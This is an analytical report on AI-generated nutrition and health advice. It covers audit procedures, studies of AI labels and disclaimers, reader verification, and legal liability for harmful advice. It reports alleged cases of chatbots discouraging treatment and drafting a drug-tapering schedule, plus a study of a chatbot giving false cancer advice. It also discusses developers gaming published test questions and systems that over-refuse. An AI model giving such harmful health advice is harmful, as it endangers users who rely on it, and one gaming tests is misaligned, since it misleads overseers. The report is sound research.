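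The audits also rarely compare chatbots with what people would otherwise have read, but *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, a study of kidney disease, compares four models with a patient forum. Experts gave ChatGPT-4o's answers an average accuracy score of 3.60 and the forum's answers 2.49. All four models scored higher than the forum overall, although they scored lower on diet than on other subjects. A mediocre chatbot may therefore be an improvement for people who would otherwise rely on a forum.

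### A validation procedure for nutrition summaries

Audits of chatbot advice need adapting before they can be used on AI summaries, because summaries also have to represent their sources fairly. The procedure below combines methods from these audits with two proposals from October 2026. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose VALID-Diet, a staged method for testing AI dietary advice, in *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*. Ruíz Núñez's (2026) proposal, in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, concerns advice for people with cancer. Nobody has yet tested either proposal as a whole.

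Before anyone reads a summary, one dietitian lists what a reader needs to know from the sources for each test question, and another checks the list. The reviewers then pair every claim in the summary with the passage that is supposed to support it, to find invented or distorted claims. They also check the summary for each item on the list, to find omissions. The table shows the main checks, using the salt substitute trial as the example.

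| Check | What the reviewers ask | Salt substitute trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom did the study include and exclude? | People in rural China who had had a stroke, or were 60 or older with high blood pressure; nobody with serious kidney disease |
| Comparison | What was the alternative? | Regular salt |
| Effect size | How big is the difference in absolute terms? | 29 strokes a year per 1,000 people instead of 34 |
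| Certainty | How strong is the evidence, and on which scale? | Low certainty, according to the World Health Organization |
| Disagreement | Do other good studies or guidelines differ? | A trial in care homes found more high potassium readings; British guidance warns several groups against the product |

A short summary cannot include everything in the table, so the reviewers should ask whether an omission would change what some reader does. Leaving out the kidney exclusion could, but leaving out that the researchers assigned whole villages would not. The reviewers should also look for claims broader than the source, which researchers have already shown how to count.

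An LLM can do much of this matching, with people checking a sample, but it should not judge harm. Fatyanosa and colleagues found that an LLM's ratings were comparable to experts' for factual accuracy and completeness but unreliable for safety.

Dietitians should therefore rate possible harm, but they don't always agree either. In the same study, two experts agreed well on accuracy (kappa 0.78) but barely better than chance on safety (0.16). Zhou and colleagues' five raters, who had trained on examples of unsafe answers and made a yes-or-no judgement, reached 0.82 on safety. Clear criteria probably help a lot, but raters who have learned the same rules can also miss the same problems, so it would be sensible to include at least one dietitian who did not help to write the criteria.

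An audit's average score should not hide a seriously dangerous answer. Ruíz Núñez proposes safety flags that work as vetoes, so that an answer's clarity and friendliness cannot make up for dangerous advice. Under VALID-Diet, a credible severe failure leads to restrictions on that use of the system until the developer has found the cause and retested the system. However, one odd answer or one strict rater could block a useful system, and Xu, Xing and colleagues concede that such a rule may be unstable in small tests. A reasonable compromise is to have a second group of dietitians confirm the danger, then ask the question another 20 times to see how often the dangerous advice recurs. The reviewers should also count unnecessary refusals, because a system that refuses everything would never trigger a veto.

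Another useful test in VALID-Diet is to change one detail about the user and see whether the advice changes as it should. For the salt substitute, the tester would ask the same question with and without "I have kidney disease". Each version needs several runs because the wording of the answers varies even when the question is the same.

Next, laypeople should read the summaries and answer questions about them, such as whether someone with kidney disease could rely on the result, how many of 1,000 people like those in the trial would avoid a stroke each year, and what they themselves would do after reading the summary. If 80 of 100 readers answer a question correctly, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is small enough to find a badly misleading sentence. The readers should include people with little education and people who have the relevant illness, but the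 researchers must correct any misunderstanding before the readers leave.

Auditors need to repeat the tests when the developer changes the model, its instructions or the way the system finds sources. They should also keep some questions secret, because otherwise a developer could fix the answers to the published questions without improving anything else.

There is evidence that several of these steps find faults, but no evidence yet that systems passing all of them do less harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow users of validated systems and users of ordinary ones, and compare the harm in each group.

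### Who could run it and pay for it

The expert part of this procedure is not very expensive. If a test has 60 questions, the system answers each one five times, and three dietitians each spend five minutes on every answer, the review takes 75 hours of work. Preparing the lists and testing lay readers would add to the cost, but the total would still be trivial for a large developer.

Developers should pay for the general test, but a company that chooses its own questions and raters can make the test easy. It would be better for a university or a professional association of dietitians to run it, with access to each new chatbot version before release. An auditor that depends on one company's fees may still be lenient, so several developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their number of users, and the auditor could publish every result.

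An organization that deploys a chatbot can run a smaller test of its own. *An artificial intelligence-based chatbot as a tool for promoting nutrition* describes one that the team behind a Swahili nutrition chatbot in Tanzania ran before release. Two dietitians wrote 150 questions and agreed on the answers, and a third rated the chatbot's replies. A charity could start with far fewer questions if it chose those where a wrong answer would be most dangerous for the people it serves.

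Public research funders are the natural source of money for studies of what readers understand and do, because the results would be useful for every system and no single company has much reason to pay for them. Universities can also keep auditing chatbots without the companies' permission, though outside researchers cannot always tell which version of a model they are testing. A centre at Wake Forest University's medical school funded Tiller and colleagues' work.

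## Warnings, labels and sources: what readers do with them

Audits cannot catch every bad answer before someone reads it, so developers also tell readers that a text comes from an AI or may contain mistakes, and expect them to take care. But readers may miss these disclosures or not know what to do about them.

Disclosures about AI summaries come in four main kinds. The table applies them to the salt substitute trial.

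| What the reader learns | Constructed example | What the reader could do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the text | "ChatGPT wrote this text." | Trust it more or less, depending on their opinion of AI |
| The text may be wrong | "AI answers may include mistakes." | Check all of it, or carry on as before |
| Which sources the AI used | A link to the 2021 trial | Open the link and compare |
| Whom the finding does not apply to | "The trial excluded people with serious kidney disease." | Work out whether they belong to that group, and ask a doctor if they do |

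A disclosure reduces harm if it changes what the right people do. A warning that put everyone off the salt substitute would protect people with failing kidneys, but it would also deter people at high risk of a stroke, who might benefit from it. Most experiments on disclosure measure average trust, which cannot show whose behaviour a warning changes.

### An AI label on nutrition advice

In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) tested a one-line disclosure on 774 German adults. They asked the free version of ChatGPT three questions that dietitians often hear, about diets, supplements and snacks, and used the answers unchanged. Each participant read one of the three texts, and about half saw a line directly below it: "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The others saw no source. Everyone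 rated the text on seven-point scales.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | With the AI label | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.21 | 5.38 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.38 | 4.47 |
| Willingness to share it | 3.65 | 3.61 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The label may have lowered trust very slightly, since the difference in trust became significant when the researchers included 54 people who had asked them not to use their answers. Its effect on people's intention to follow the advice was close to zero.

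One reason is that most people missed the label. When the researchers later asked whether the text had named its author, 58.5% of those who were shown the label said no, and only 135 of the 383 (35%) could name ChatGPT or AI. Some may have read the label and forgotten it, because they rated the text and drafted a message to a friend before being asked. Members of a paid online panel may also read less carefully than someone with a real question about their diet. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition, who probably needed the label least, were more likely to identify the source.

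People also rarely mentioned AI when they passed the advice on. Of the 569 people who wrote the message to a friend, 17 (3%) did. The paper's discussion section wrongly describes this as 3% of those who noticed the label, but about half of the 569 had never seen one. If all 17 were among the 135 who could name the source, about one in eight of that group mentioned AI, which is still few but much higher than 3%.

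A nutrition scientist had checked all three texts and found them accurate, so participants were right to trust them. The experiment shows that the label did not put people off good advice, but not whether it would protect them from bad advice. A line that most people miss is unlikely to give much protection. König and colleagues chose accurate texts for ethical reasons, to avoid spreading misinformation.

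### Labels on research summaries

People who do notice an AI label don't respond to it consistently. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to read abstracts of papers in that field. The papers' authors had written some of the abstracts, a small open-weight model had written others from the full paper, and the same model had edited the rest. The researchers told half the participants which kind they were reading and let the others guess.

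Participants guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, about as often as chance would predict. They mistook 20 of the 33 abstracts written by the model for human work. The table shows the estimated average trust in each kind, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
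| Written by the authors, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust even in abstracts written entirely by the model. That is hard to reconcile with a rise of 0.03 points. They seem to have concluded this because only the higher figure differed significantly from zero, but that doesn't mean the two figures differ from each other. Disclosure may well have increased trust in the other two kinds of abstract, and 55% of the participants who knew the sources preferred the edited version.

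Earlier studies mostly found the opposite. The paper cites a series of 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that machine learning experts see disclosure as a sign of integrity, so their result may not apply to someone reading about cholesterol. Neither reaction helps readers much, because they can't tell from the fact that an AI wrote a summary whether it left out a caveat, or how much to adjust their trust.

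### Where Google puts its warning

Google has said that AI Overviews will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. In February 2026 Gregory reported in the Guardian that no such warning appeared when readers first saw medical advice. They had to click "Show more" and scroll to the end of the longer text to find, in smaller, lighter type, advice to consult a professional and the statement that "AI responses may include mistakes". Tom Bishop of Anthony Nolan, a blood cancer charity, wanted the warning to come first and in the same size as the rest of the text.

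Google did not dispute where the warning was or how it looked, but replied that Overviews often recommend medical attention in the text itself "when appropriate". This defence is reasonable in principle, because a sentence about when to see a doctor is more useful than a standard notice. In practice, its strength depends on the kind of question. In the audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025, only 11% of Overviews suggested consulting a professional. In the later test based on doctors' criteria, Overviews handled emergencies well but left out many other caveats. Diet questions are rarely emergencies, so the defence is probably weaker for them.

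Moving the warning to the top would cost Google almost nothing and help some readers. But most people missed the German label even though it was directly below a short text, so better placement alone may not help much. The wording is also a problem, because a patient with pancreatic cancer who reads that AI may make mistakes has no particular reason to doubt the sentence about avoiding fat.

### How often chatbots add a disclaimer

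Chatbots seem to have almost entirely stopped warning users that they are not medical professionals or cannot give medical advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 models 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted how many answers explicitly included such a warning.

| Year of the model's release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
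|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline in disclaimers is real but less steady than the yearly figures suggest. The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the yearly figures are simple averages, the other eight models released in 2024 averaged just over 1%, so most developers had abandoned this kind of disclaimer a year earlier than the table implies. None of the five question categories was about nutrition, and the closest, medication safety, had the lowest disclaimer rate (2.5% across all years).

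Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave four models 227 real questions from patients in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. The advice was more urgent when the symptoms were. The models included GPT-4o and Grok 3, which had few or no disclaimers by Sharma's count. But the researchers had selected patients with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen a doctor, and "see a doctor" is an obvious reply to them, so someone who asks whether a salt substitute is healthy may not get the same advice.

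Disclaimer rates also vary with the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found disclaimers in 82.8% of written answers about back pain, compared with 28% of answers about images. A company could therefore truthfully quote a high or a low rate.

The loss of the disclaimer "I am not a doctor" may not matter much, since few people think ChatGPT is a doctor. Advice to see a doctor at least gives readers something to do. Evidence on whether either kind of statement changes behaviour is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers alone had little effect, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Too many referrals, however, send people to busy clinics with questions that a good answer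 could have settled.

A warning is most useful when it appears more often on bad answers than on good ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are dangerous. If all 100 have a warning, an answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the warning appears on 8 of the dangerous answers and 12 of the others, then 8 of the 20 answers with a warning are dangerous (40%), compared with 2 of the 80 without one (2.5%). Current disclaimers may not work like this. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. The study used only ten fictional cases of eye emergencies, but any developer could run the same comparison on thousands of its own model's answers.

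### A friendly chatbot that gave false health advice

Readers may be less careful when a chatbot is more conversational. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 adults use an AI health assistant that gave them false information, and randomly assigned each participant to a more or a less conversational version. The false information included the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) that the dialogue was scripted and that the more conversational version made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter.

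People trusted the chatty version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the chatty style's effect on a common prejudice that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. According to the newspaper, the style did not make people think the assistant more accurate or objective. The extra trust therefore did not come from the quality of the information, and a developer that gives its chatbot a warm manner for health questions should expect people to believe its mistakes more readily too.

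The experiment also tested ways of encouraging people to check the answer. One group had no means of checking, another saw only a cue, a third had to click a button to check before going on, and the last could choose whether to click. Trust fell only among people who checked, and the cue alone made no difference. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, whereas Век describes it as a checking button that did not work. If it was a button, this part of the experiment provides little evidence about warnings.

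When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people checked. Those 61 may already have been more sceptical, so the group that had to check provides better evidence that checking itself reduces trust. But the researchers had built a check that worked, and all the claims they studied were false. In a real product, the button would have to lead to something more reliable than the chatbot, and it should not reduce people's trust in correct answers. A compulsory check before every answer would also drive users away, though they might tolerate one for a few subjects where a mistake is dangerous, such as potassium in kidney disease.

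### Links that reassure

A list of sources lets readers check an answer, but it may also make them feel that they don't need to. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 Germans AI search answers about the 2024 European elections and randomly varied the answers' features. Participants mostly wanted to check answers they already doubted. Neither a disclaimer nor cited sources made them significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to.

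It can be sensible to check less when an answer cites a good source, because nobody has time to verify everything, but the link may not support the sentence beside it. By the stricter of the two counts of Google's Overviews, the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements. A link to a famous hospital can then make a claim seem trustworthy even though the hospital never published it. The experiment measured what people said they would do, and it was about politics rather than food, but there is no obvious reason why people would be more suspicious of a medical journal than of an election authority.

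Readers who check a source can still miss what a summary left out. Someone who follows a link from a summary of the salt substitute trial will often reach only the abstract, which gives the same numbers but doesn't mention that the trial excluded people with kidney disease.

Few people seem to check the health information they get from chatbots. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked it, and 30 had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, so people may have checked less partly because they acted on the information less. These figures are only a rough guide, because they cover just 63 users and date from a time when fewer people consulted chatbots.

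### Five questions for readers

Another approach is to teach people how to check AI answers. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* (Yeh, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a clinic in Taiwan, suggests five questions to ask before acting on an AI's answer about nutrition. The questions are meant mainly for estimates of what a food contains. The table shows how each would work for a packaged meal and for a summary of the salt substitute trial.

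| Question | Packaged meal | Salt substitute trial |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the information come from? | Compare the sodium figure with the label | Look for the trial behind the claim |
| Is the serving size right? | Check whether the figure covers the whole pack | Mostly irrelevant |
| What did the AI assume? | Look for sauces it could not see in the photo | Realise that it assumed healthy kidneys |
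| Is the answer consistent, and does it match an authoritative source? | Ask again and compare with the label | Ask again and compare with official guidance |
| Could acting on it affect health? | Ask a dietitian if on a strict low-sodium diet | Ask a doctor or pharmacist |

The questions suit packaged food because the right answer is printed on the box. Asking twice can help because a model's answer can change. When the clinic's researchers repeatedly gave five AI models photos of the same eight meals, the models' sodium estimates had a standard deviation of up to 69% of the average.

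These questions work less well for research. A model that leaves out the kidney warning every time will look consistent, and a reader who doesn't know that the product contains potassium has little reason to wonder about kidneys. The last question would protect the man with kidney disease only if he suspects that salt could harm him. For summaries of studies, a sixth question would be worth adding: "Did the study include people like me?"

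Nobody has measured whether the five questions help, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing whether people can find the errors in plausible but flawed AI answers without hints. They also warn that people could become more confident without becoming more accurate, and that repeatedly questioning a chatbot could expose them to more misinformation. Checking may be hardest for people who read poorly, have a disability, lack a good internet connection or don't speak the language of the sources.

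### Naming the people a finding does not cover

None of the experiments described here tested a caveat about who took part in a study, though that seems the most promising disclosure. It takes one sentence and requires no research by the reader. Readers it doesn't concern can safely ignore it, as a healthy 50-year-old can ignore a warning about kidney disease.

Some readers may not recognise that a caveat applies to them. Some people with kidney disease don't know they have it, and others may not realise that one of their tablets is a "potassium-sparing diuretic", so a good caveat would name the common drugs. Laypeople also tend to read research findings broadly, even when the wording is cautious, and might apply a finding to everyone despite an exclusion that a summary mentions only in passing.

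Researchers could run a simple test of the caveat by showing people a summary of the salt substitute trial, with or without the caveat, and asking whether they would switch. One group would have kidney disease, and the other would have healthy kidneys but a high risk of stroke. The caveat works if fewer people in the first group would switch without asking a doctor, while the answers in the second group stay about the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the first group, the researchers would need about 80 people for each version of the summary. To rule out a change of 10 percentage points in the second group, they would need roughly 300 to 400 for each version.

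### Can a warning move responsibility to the reader?

Critics argue that warnings let companies avoid responsibility by leaving the hardest part of the job to the people least able to do it. The experiments give this objection a lot of support. Many people don't notice a label or don't check when they can, and in the German experiment those who missed it tended to be less educated and to know less about nutrition. It is unrealistic to ask such readers to judge whether a trial in rural China applies to them, especially when the company has already given them a confident answer.

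Adults are entitled to information and to make their own choices. A woman with high blood pressure may reasonably decide to try a salt substitute without seeing a doctor first, and it would be patronising for a chatbot to refuse to discuss it. Information can also be valuable when most people ignore it. Few shoppers read the list of ingredients on a biscuit packet, but it is still useful because someone with a nut allergy will. For the same reason, it is worth telling people that an AI wrote a text, even if the law doesn't require it and their trust doesn't change.

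But this reply supports specific disclosures much better than general ones. A list of ingredients works because it names what is in the food. "AI responses may include mistakes" is like the warning "may contain something you are allergic to", from which a person with an allergy would learn nothing. A right to choose also implies a right to the facts the choice depends on. If a summary doesn't mention that a study excluded people with kidney disease, a reader with kidney disease has not chosen to take a risk, because he doesn't know there is one.

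A company should therefore be able to pass responsibility to readers only as far as it gave them information they could use. If an Overview states clearly, at the top, that people with serious kidney disease should not switch without asking their doctor, and a man who knows he has the disease switches anyway, most of the blame is his. If the only warning available was a general notice behind a "Show more" button, he bears hardly any of the blame. Links shift some responsibility for claims that a layperson could check by reading the page, but very little for a caveat that appears only in the full text of a medical paper.

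## Who is liable for wrong advice in print and from AI

A warning can shift some of the blame to the reader, but liability depends on what the law counts as a fault or a defect. Courts decided who pays for harmful health advice in print long before chatbots existed, and those rulings are the starting point for cases about AI.

### A mushroom guide, a diet book and a horseradish remedy

In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which of the mushrooms they had picked were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's US publisher, alleging that the book was misleading about the deadliest species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and distributed them, but had neither written nor edited the book.

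One of the readers' claims was for product liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) rejected the claim. He distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. Product liability law was made for things like tyres and insecticides, and he feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful error. The readers suggested applying the rule only to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but he saw no clear way to separate those from other books.

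The readers also claimed that Putnam had been negligent. Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books unless it takes on that duty. Putnam also did not have to warn readers that the book might be incomplete, because it could not have known which warnings to give without checking the contents. The court did not decide whether the book's authors were liable.

A Pennsylvania case against a publisher involved a liquid protein diet. Patricia Smith bought *The Last Chance Diet* in January 1977 and followed its diet under her doctor's care. She lost more than 100 pounds and died of heart failure that summer. The publisher, Lyle Stuart, was much more involved than Putnam. He had tried the diet himself, proposed the book to its author, and asked a Harvard nutrition researcher to review the proofs. The two sides disputed whether he had made the changes that mattered.

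Stuart's company won anyway. Judge Tamilia held in *First Amendment Protects Deadly Diet Books* (1989), the court's opinion in Smith v. Linn, that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the book, and that a book is not a product under product liability law. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the result in *Smith v. Linn* (1991). The ruling concerns only the publisher because all the other defendants had already settled or been dismissed from the case.

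In the European case, an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain on 31 December 2016 and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a painful toxic skin reaction. *Newspaper Advice that Causes Damage Is Not Covered* (Mantrovs, 2023) explains that the column's author was a member of a religious order and not one of the paper's own journalists.

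The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product. The judges regarded the advice as a service and the newspaper as the medium that carried it. A product is defective because of its own characteristics, and the advice about horseradish did not concern the newspaper's characteristics or use. The reader therefore could not claim compensation without proving fault, but the judges left open a claim under national law that the publisher or author had been careless.

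### Which side of the line is an AI answer on?

The three courts drew much the same distinction between a physically defective product and wrong information. The newspaper would have been defective if its ink had burned the reader's fingers, but it was not defective for printing a recipe that burned her ankle.

Some technical tools are an exception. Several US courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the mushroom hunters argued that their guide was similar. Sneed compared a chart to a compass, which people use directly, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. Tamilia thought charts were different because a small class of users trusts them absolutely. He also distinguished diet books from the instructions a manufacturer supplies with a medicine.

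An AI answer resembles both a book and a chart. Like the mushroom guide, it consists of words and harms people only if they believe it and act on it. But software produces it in response to one person's question, and that person may apply it directly. A chatbot's calculation of how much potassium someone can safely eat each day is a lot like a reading from a chart, while a summary of a trial is closer to a book.

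Some of the reasons for protecting publishers don't fit AI developers. Putnam passed on a finished work by somebody else, whereas a developer's own system writes the summary, so there is no separate author for the reader to sue. A developer can also test its system on thousands of questions before release. But Sneed's worry about ideas still applies. If developers had to pay for every error, they might make their chatbots refuse all questions about food, which would leave many people worse informed. That is a good reason not to hold developers liable for mistakes they could not reasonably have prevented, but it doesn't justify excusing carelessness.

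### Negligence, product liability and free speech in the US

Someone who sues for negligence in the US must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. In a suit over an AI summary, the duty is likely to be disputed first, because the developer will cite the mushroom case. That case is not a complete defence, because Sneed was a federal judge interpreting California law. California's own courts, where people have filed several suits against OpenAI, do not have to agree with him.

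Under product liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, at least in theory. They must show that the system was a product and that it had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. In many states, a design claim requires evidence that a safer design was feasible. Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment could help show this, because full documents and better instructions cut the share of misleading conclusions by more than half. A developer could reply that the safer version costs more or takes longer, and a jury might have to decide whether that justified not using it.

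The First Amendment can limit both kinds of claim, because an order to pay damages can deter speech as effectively as a ban. It is not settled whether this protection covers text that no human wrote. Developers can argue that they made editorial choices when they trained the model, and that users have a right to receive information. Critics reply that a program has no ideas to express. Even if the answer counts as speech, that would not rule out liability, since a doctor can be liable for malpractice for giving careless advice, which is also speech.

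A court might treat an AI app as a product in some respects but not others, as a federal judge in Florida did in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its app, died by suicide. The judge let most of the case go ahead and was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She treated the app as a product as far as the claims concerned defects in its design, but not as far as they concerned the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

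The judge's distinction suggests framing a claim about diet advice as a complaint about the system's design, for example that it has no step that checks whom a study excluded. Saying that a sentence was wrong is a complaint about an idea, the kind the mushroom hunters lost with. Lawyers can easily turn one kind of complaint into the other, so courts may eventually find the distinction too easy to get around.

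### Section 230 and the missing caveat

Internet companies have another defence in the US. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If someone posts a dangerous diet on a forum, an injured reader can generally sue the poster but not the forum. The protection does not cover information that the service itself created or developed, even in part.

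An answer that a chatbot composes looks like the company's own content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI, although judges don't have to follow what lawmakers say about a law after it passes. Google has a better argument for its AI Overviews than OpenAI has for an answer from training alone, because an Overview is based on web pages and links to them. If an Overview copied a false sentence word for word from a hospital's website, Section 230 might well protect Google.

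Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose the hospital's page recommends potassium salt "unless you have kidney disease" and the Overview leaves out that warning. Every remaining word still came from somebody else. But in a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court said that an editor who deletes "not" from the message "he did not steal the artwork" would lose the protection, because the deletion makes an innocent message defamatory. Dropping the kidney warning changes the meaning in a similar way. However, the court's example involved a deliberate deletion, and Google would argue that nobody at the company chose to remove the warning.

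### Lawsuits over chatbots' health advice

No US court seems to have decided yet whether a developer must compensate someone injured by a chatbot's health advice, but several people have sued.

The man who nearly died of a blood clot in his lung, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment and went beyond providing information to practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. In CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*, another man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment.

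In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. *ChatGPT Medical Advice Death* (Laguerre, 2026) introduces the story by stating as fact that she died after ChatGPT told her to stop the drug, but this is still an allegation.

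Accusing a chatbot of practising medicine can make negligence easier to prove. If a company breaks a law meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, a California court can presume that the company was negligent, so the injured person has less need to show what a careful developer would have done. A personal schedule for reducing a drug dose looks much more like medical practice than a general article about epilepsy does.

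This argument would be weaker for most nutrition answers. California lets people without a medical licence give nutrition advice, as long as they don't undertake to treat a disease. A chatbot could probably recommend a salt substitute as part of a healthy diet, but it might not be allowed to recommend one as a treatment for high blood pressure, which many people who ask about salt have.

### German courts disagree about AI Overviews

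German courts have ruled on AI Overviews directly, though none of the three rulings below concerned an injured reader.

The earliest, from Frankfurt in September 2025, did involve medical information. A group of plastic surgeons objected to an Overview about penis enlargement and asked the court to ban it. The judges refused because the text was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. But they thought a wrong Overview could unfairly obstruct other businesses because Google dominates search. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* points out that this could let companies use competition law against false AI texts. Competition law would be of little use to a patient, whose complaint is about an injury rather than lost customers.

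Munich's regional court went further in LG München I (2026), a case about Overviews that connected two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps. One Overview began by confirming that a company was "known for dubious business practices". The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. On 28 May 2026 the court issued an interim injunction against most of the claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation.

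The judges held that the Overviews were Google's own content because its system had summarised and assessed the search results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added advice. Google therefore could not rely on the European rules that protect services which only store other people's material. It could also have compared the Overview with the linked pages without contacting their owners. The court reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to act against, because the owners of those pages had never made the false claims.

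Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court answered that people are responsible for a false statement even if others could discover the truth. It compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which can mislead people who never open the paper. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

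In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal, and warns that some AI companies might leave places that adopt the same rule. That warning seems too pessimistic given this ruling. The publishers had complained to Google in February, and the court considered that a duty to check might arise only after such a complaint. The injunction also included no damages and did not require proof that Google was at fault.

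Four days later, a Berlin court took almost the opposite view. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's complaint that Google's Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its perfumes. The judges described the AI texts as just a new format for search results. They reasoned that an ordinary user does not expect Google to write its own content and that Google does not control what the answer contains.

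The two rulings answer different legal questions, though Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats them as part of an emerging debate. In Berlin, the company had to show that Google used its trademarks in Google's own commercial communication, which is a narrow test. The Berlin case also involved no invented connection, since other websites really did advertise the imitations. Still, it is hard to accept the judges' description of Google as having no influence on the choice of sources, since Google designs the system that finds the pages.

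For diet advice, the Munich reasoning is more convincing, but it would not be enough to win a case. That court relied mainly on claims that appeared in none of the sources. A summary that contains only true statements but omits the kidney warning is a harder case. The Frankfurt judges' approach could also leave readers unprotected if a warning that corrects the overall impression is hidden behind a "Show more" button.

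### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules that the Court of Justice applied to the horseradish column. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product can count as new, so a major update may bring an existing chatbot under the new directive.

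Under the directive, software is a product, including an AI system used over the internet, whether or not people pay for it. The developer counts as its manufacturer. An organisation that puts its own name on a system somebody else built can also count as the manufacturer if it supplies the system as part of a commercial activity. Whether a charity's free chatbot meets that condition depends on the circumstances.

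But the directive's introduction also states that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. This revives the old dispute about print. An AI developer can argue that a bad summary is information, like the horseradish recipe, and that the software that produced it worked normally. An injured reader can answer that the text is the software's own output. A newspaper still works as a newspaper whatever its columnist writes, but a chatbot's purpose is to produce suitable answers.

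The reader's argument seems logically stronger to me, but the developer has a serious reply because the drafters decided to exclude information.

 No court has applied the new rules to an AI answer, because they do not yet cover any product.

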